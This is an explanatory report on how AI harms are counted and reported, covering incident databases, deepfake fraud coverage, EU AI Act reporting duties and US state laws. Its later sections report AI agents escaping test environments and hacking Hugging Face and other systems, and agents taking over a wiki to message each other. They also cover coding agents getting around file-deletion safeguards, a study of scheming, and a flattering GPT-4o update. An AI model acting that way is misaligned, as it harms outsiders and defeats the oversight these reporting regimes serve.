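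Three forecasting models predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 deepfake incidents a month for the year after the data end. A regulator could not tell from these forecasts whether the problem would shrink or grow.

### How a blog post became a study

People want such judgements even when the data cannot support them. On 2 February 2026, Atherton posted a regular AIID roundup of 108 entries that editors had added over three months. One heading was "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian published an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

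Other outlets repeated the description, as in TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026). PaymentsJournal reported that the database had documented "more than a hundred separate deepfake incidents" between November and January. But the 108 entries covered many kinds of harm, including a robotaxi that ran over a cat and a chatbot that gave wrong tax advice. Judging by their titles, only about a quarter concerned fraud with a deepfake or a cloned voice. Some of the events had happened years earlier.

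Atherton had good grounds for calling such scams the largest and most repetitive thread in the batch. But the post was an editor's summary of recent additions and did not estimate how common the scams were or how fast they were growing. Abraham and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that the public wants declarations about AI harms, and that whoever makes them is responsible for getting them right.

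Coverage like this can also feed back into the data. *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026), an entry in the OECD monitor, is based on experts' warnings that scams would increase. A later entry, *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), combines national loss figures from the United States and Britain with a report on gambling fraud in Africa. An article about a rise in incidents can thus be counted as another incident, so the monitor's count could rise because of press attention alone.

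### What other sources could catch

Surveys avoid this loop because they do not depend on journalists. They can reach scam victims who never complained to anyone and follow gradual changes that never produce an incident. They are slow, though, and victims of a deepfake may not know that AI was involved. Platforms and AI companies can see use and misuse much sooner, but outsiders have to rely on what those companies choose to publish.

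Investigators could use system logs to find out whether scattered incidents have a common cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public databases rarely contain an agent's activity logs, its written reasoning or details of the tools it used. They want developers to keep these records and give them to investigators on request. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering to its users. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. Nobody could have traced the problem to those changes from news reports about individual conversations.

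Insurers could contribute claims that never reach the press. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that combines public incidents with private data from policyholders. They cite a precedent in medicine, the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims and used them to develop better practices that helped reduce deaths sharply.

Social media can provide evidence within minutes. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched X for conversations with AI systems that users had shared as screenshots or links. It looked for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. It identified 698 incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026.

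None of the cases was catastrophic, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider some of the behaviour a precursor to worse behaviour. For instance, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important data. The AIID recorded far fewer cases of this general kind. Its roundup for February to April 2026 lists seven failures of AI agents and workflow software, which Atherton noted as an uptick.

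Monthly incidents in the X data rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. Growing use of AI agents might, and the comparison does not correct for that. Screenshots can also be faked, and people who post about AI on X are not typical users. The search is more useful for spotting a new kind of behaviour quickly than for measuring how common it is.

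## What do reporting laws in the EU and elsewhere add?

Companies often learn of harms that no journalist has heard about, and a law can require them to tell a regulator. The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, one for high-risk AI systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own reporting laws. Mandatory reports could fill some gaps in the AIID and the OECD monitor, but these laws leave out much of what the databases record. Under the EU rules, the reports also go to officials rather than to the public.

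### The two EU duties

Both duties apply to a "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition, which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
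- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's list resembles the OECD's four kinds of harm but is stricter. Under the OECD's wording, any disruption of critical infrastructure can make an event an AI incident, while the Act counts only disruption that is serious and irreversible. The Act also excludes near misses. DLA Piper adds that many of the terms are vague or undefined, so companies have some room to decide that an event was not serious.

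Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The provider is usually the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name. It must report as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If it does not yet have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report first.

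The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the cause until it has informed the authorities. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must notify the European Commission of every serious incident, even if they took no action.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's legal term for the most capable models. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the deadline as "without undue delay", with no number of days. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, supply the missing detail for companies that choose to sign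 the Code. The two sets of deadlines are similar, and both run from the day the company learns of the incident:

| Outcome | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | no separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

After the first report, companies that have signed the Code send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Each report covers the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause. This is much more than a news article usually contains, and close to what investigators would need to find a cause shared by several incidents.

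The Act never mentions near misses, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points to three measures in the Code that treat them as evidence. For example, a company must reassess its whole safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. But it does not have to report near misses to the AI Office, so the Office might not learn of smaller events that may come before a serious one.

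### When the duties take effect

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 73's status is more complicated because the EU amended the Act just before most of it took effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out. The requirements for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

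The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act already formally applies, because the amended Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 73 among the exceptions. However, the exceptions do include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A provider can hardly owe a report on a high-risk system before the law treats any system as high-risk, so Article 73 probably has no practical effect until December 2027.

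The Omnibus also removes machinery from the full high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent duties, including incident reporting, to the EU's machinery rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists as the first aim of the reporting duty an early warning system that would let authorities spot harmful patterns.

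### What the OECD contributes

The European Commission issued the draft guidance with a reporting template. According to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the EU approach seeks alignment with both the OECD monitor and the common reporting framework that the OECD published in 2025. The framework lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the date, the kind of harm, the people affected and the task the AI system was performing.

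If regulators in different countries used the same criteria, they could compare their cases, and researchers could match official categories with those in the public databases. Shared criteria would affect only the form of reports and would not give either database a role in enforcing the Act. A company does not have to report an incident just because the OECD monitor lists it, and incidents reported to a market surveillance authority are not automatically added to the monitor.

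Companies that sign the Code must look for serious incidents in outside sources, including media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other third parties a way to report them. An AIID entry could therefore alert a company to an incident that it then has to report. In the invented suicide case, a company that had missed the articles in March might learn of the death from the database and investigate.

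### A test case: OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing internally had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. It updated its statement on 29 July. OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether it had to.

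One dispute is over whether the harm meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, that nobody died, no critical infrastructure went down, and there was no infringement of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. On that reading, the incident arguably falls short. The Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. OpenAI has also signed the Code, which sets a five-day limit for reporting such breaches.

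The OECD monitor lists the same event as an incident. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes the damage to Hugging Face's infrastructure as a disruption. So the event can be an AI incident under the OECD's definition without being a serious incident under the other.

The other dispute is over whether the reporting duty covers testing. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the duty, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on it. In comments relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, also thinks the Act does not cover testing.

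A Commission official, speaking anonymously in the same article, took a different view, saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but considers it enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) also conclude that this incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be.

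Küsters's reading seems closer to the wording of the exemption, but the Commission's is closer to the purpose of the duty, because a break-in at another company harms outsiders whether or not the model was for sale. The answer may also depend on which model was involved. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. The OECD monitor's entry lists GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models.

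The AI Office continued to pursue the matter after OpenAI's report. According to Constantin (2026), *AI must remain under human direction*, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a similar incident, had both voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

OpenAI did not report every incident of this type. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had allegedly targeted in May. Independent security researchers had revealed the case. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for flaws to exploit.

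In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, mostly messages to each other. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI filed a report. About ten days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not filed one. Two news outlets that follow the subject closely disagree on whether a report exists, so nobody outside the Commission and the company can count the reports.

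### Could the reports serve as an indicator?

To track harm across society, researchers would need the reports in one place, access to the totals, and figures on exposure. The EU rules do most to meet the first need. National authorities report every serious incident to the Commission, which includes the AI Office, so one institution will eventually receive reports under both duties. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports, even in anonymous form. It also does not require providers to report how many people use a system or how often, so the Commission could not calculate harm per use from the reports alone.

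The Commission does not yet seem to have a reliable count of even the best-known cases. It has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and where these affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Act's panel of independent scientific experts has also raised the concern that many incidents go unreported.

Some incidents may go unreported because the company has not noticed them. Outside researchers found both the wiki and the RubyGems activity. A legal duty makes a company more likely to report what it knows, but it helps much less with harms that nobody detects or connects to AI. From December 2027, the provider of a biased credit-scoring model may have to report the bias, but only after someone has found the pattern.

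The duties also don't cover some categories of harm. The apps behind most deepfake scams, for instance, are probably neither high-risk systems nor models with systemic risk. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, because separate EU rules cover other incidents. A count of deaths reported under Article 73 would therefore omit patients killed by a faulty diagnostic system.

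Changes in the law will affect the trend too. If authorities receive 50 reports in the first year after December 2027 and 150 in the second, the harm could have tripled, or companies could have learned what they need to report. The addition of regulated products in August 2028 would also raise the number. After a few years, the probability that an incident is reported might stabilize. It could then be steadier than in the news-based databases, because the same companies would report under the same rules each year, regardless of what interested journalists.

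California's reporting duty for self-driving cars is useful because it is narrow and public. Operators must report every collision, which leaves them little room to argue over what is serious, and outside researchers can use the reports. Neither EU duty gives researchers similar data.

### State laws in the US

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when AI agents break out of a test environment, according to Fischer and Presta. After one of its agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government. It did so by writing to a general public inbox, and later apologised. Google took nearly two months to acknowledge publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked.

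The main US reporting rules are state laws. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. They use essentially the same definition but set a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours.

That definition is narrow. Under SB 53, for instance, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the standard, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference to the cases above.

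SB 53 requires more publication than the EU rules do. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a public indicator. But the first report could be almost empty after a year in which agents hacked several organisations. Readers might take that as good news, when it would mainly reflect how narrowly the law defines an incident.

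### Why companies share so little

In June 2026, McGregor, the founder of the AIID, said that companies and governments share so little incident data because of legal liability and politics, and proposed starting with security incidents. OpenAI's experience over the following months supports the point about liability. A legal non-profit sued the company over the Hugging Face breach, a case OpenAI calls completely without merit, and the Federal Trade Commission reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny lists both developments.

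To reduce this fear, the Code of Practice states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis thinks this lets a company survive making a report, though the report could still harm it. The statement may help in dealings with the Commission, but it would not stop someone in California from suing over the same events.

Security is a sensible place to start incident reporting. A break-in usually has a date and a victim who can confirm it, and a report is usually of immediate use because others may have the same weakness. Software companies also have long experience of disclosing flaws through shared catalogues. But a reporting system limited to security would reveal little about self-harm linked to chatbots, biased credit scores or most fraud, so it would be a poor measure of society-wide risk.

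The case for a broad legal duty to report incidents rests on how companies behave when disclosure is voluntary. Küsters calls their willingness to disclose a weak foundation for a security regime, and wants the European Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents in pre-release tests. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft.

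Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. They also found that existing proposals differ in their policy goals and sometimes conflict in their design. Investigators who want to prevent a repeat need a detailed account of each event, which also exposes the company to lawsuits, while researchers measuring a trend need less detail but much wider coverage.

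Totals might be enough for the second purpose. The best evidence on chatbots and self-harm came from percentages that OpenAI chose to publish. A law could require every large provider to publish such figures each year, along with its number of users. This would create less legal risk for companies than reporting each case, and the user numbers would supply the exposure data that incident reports lack.
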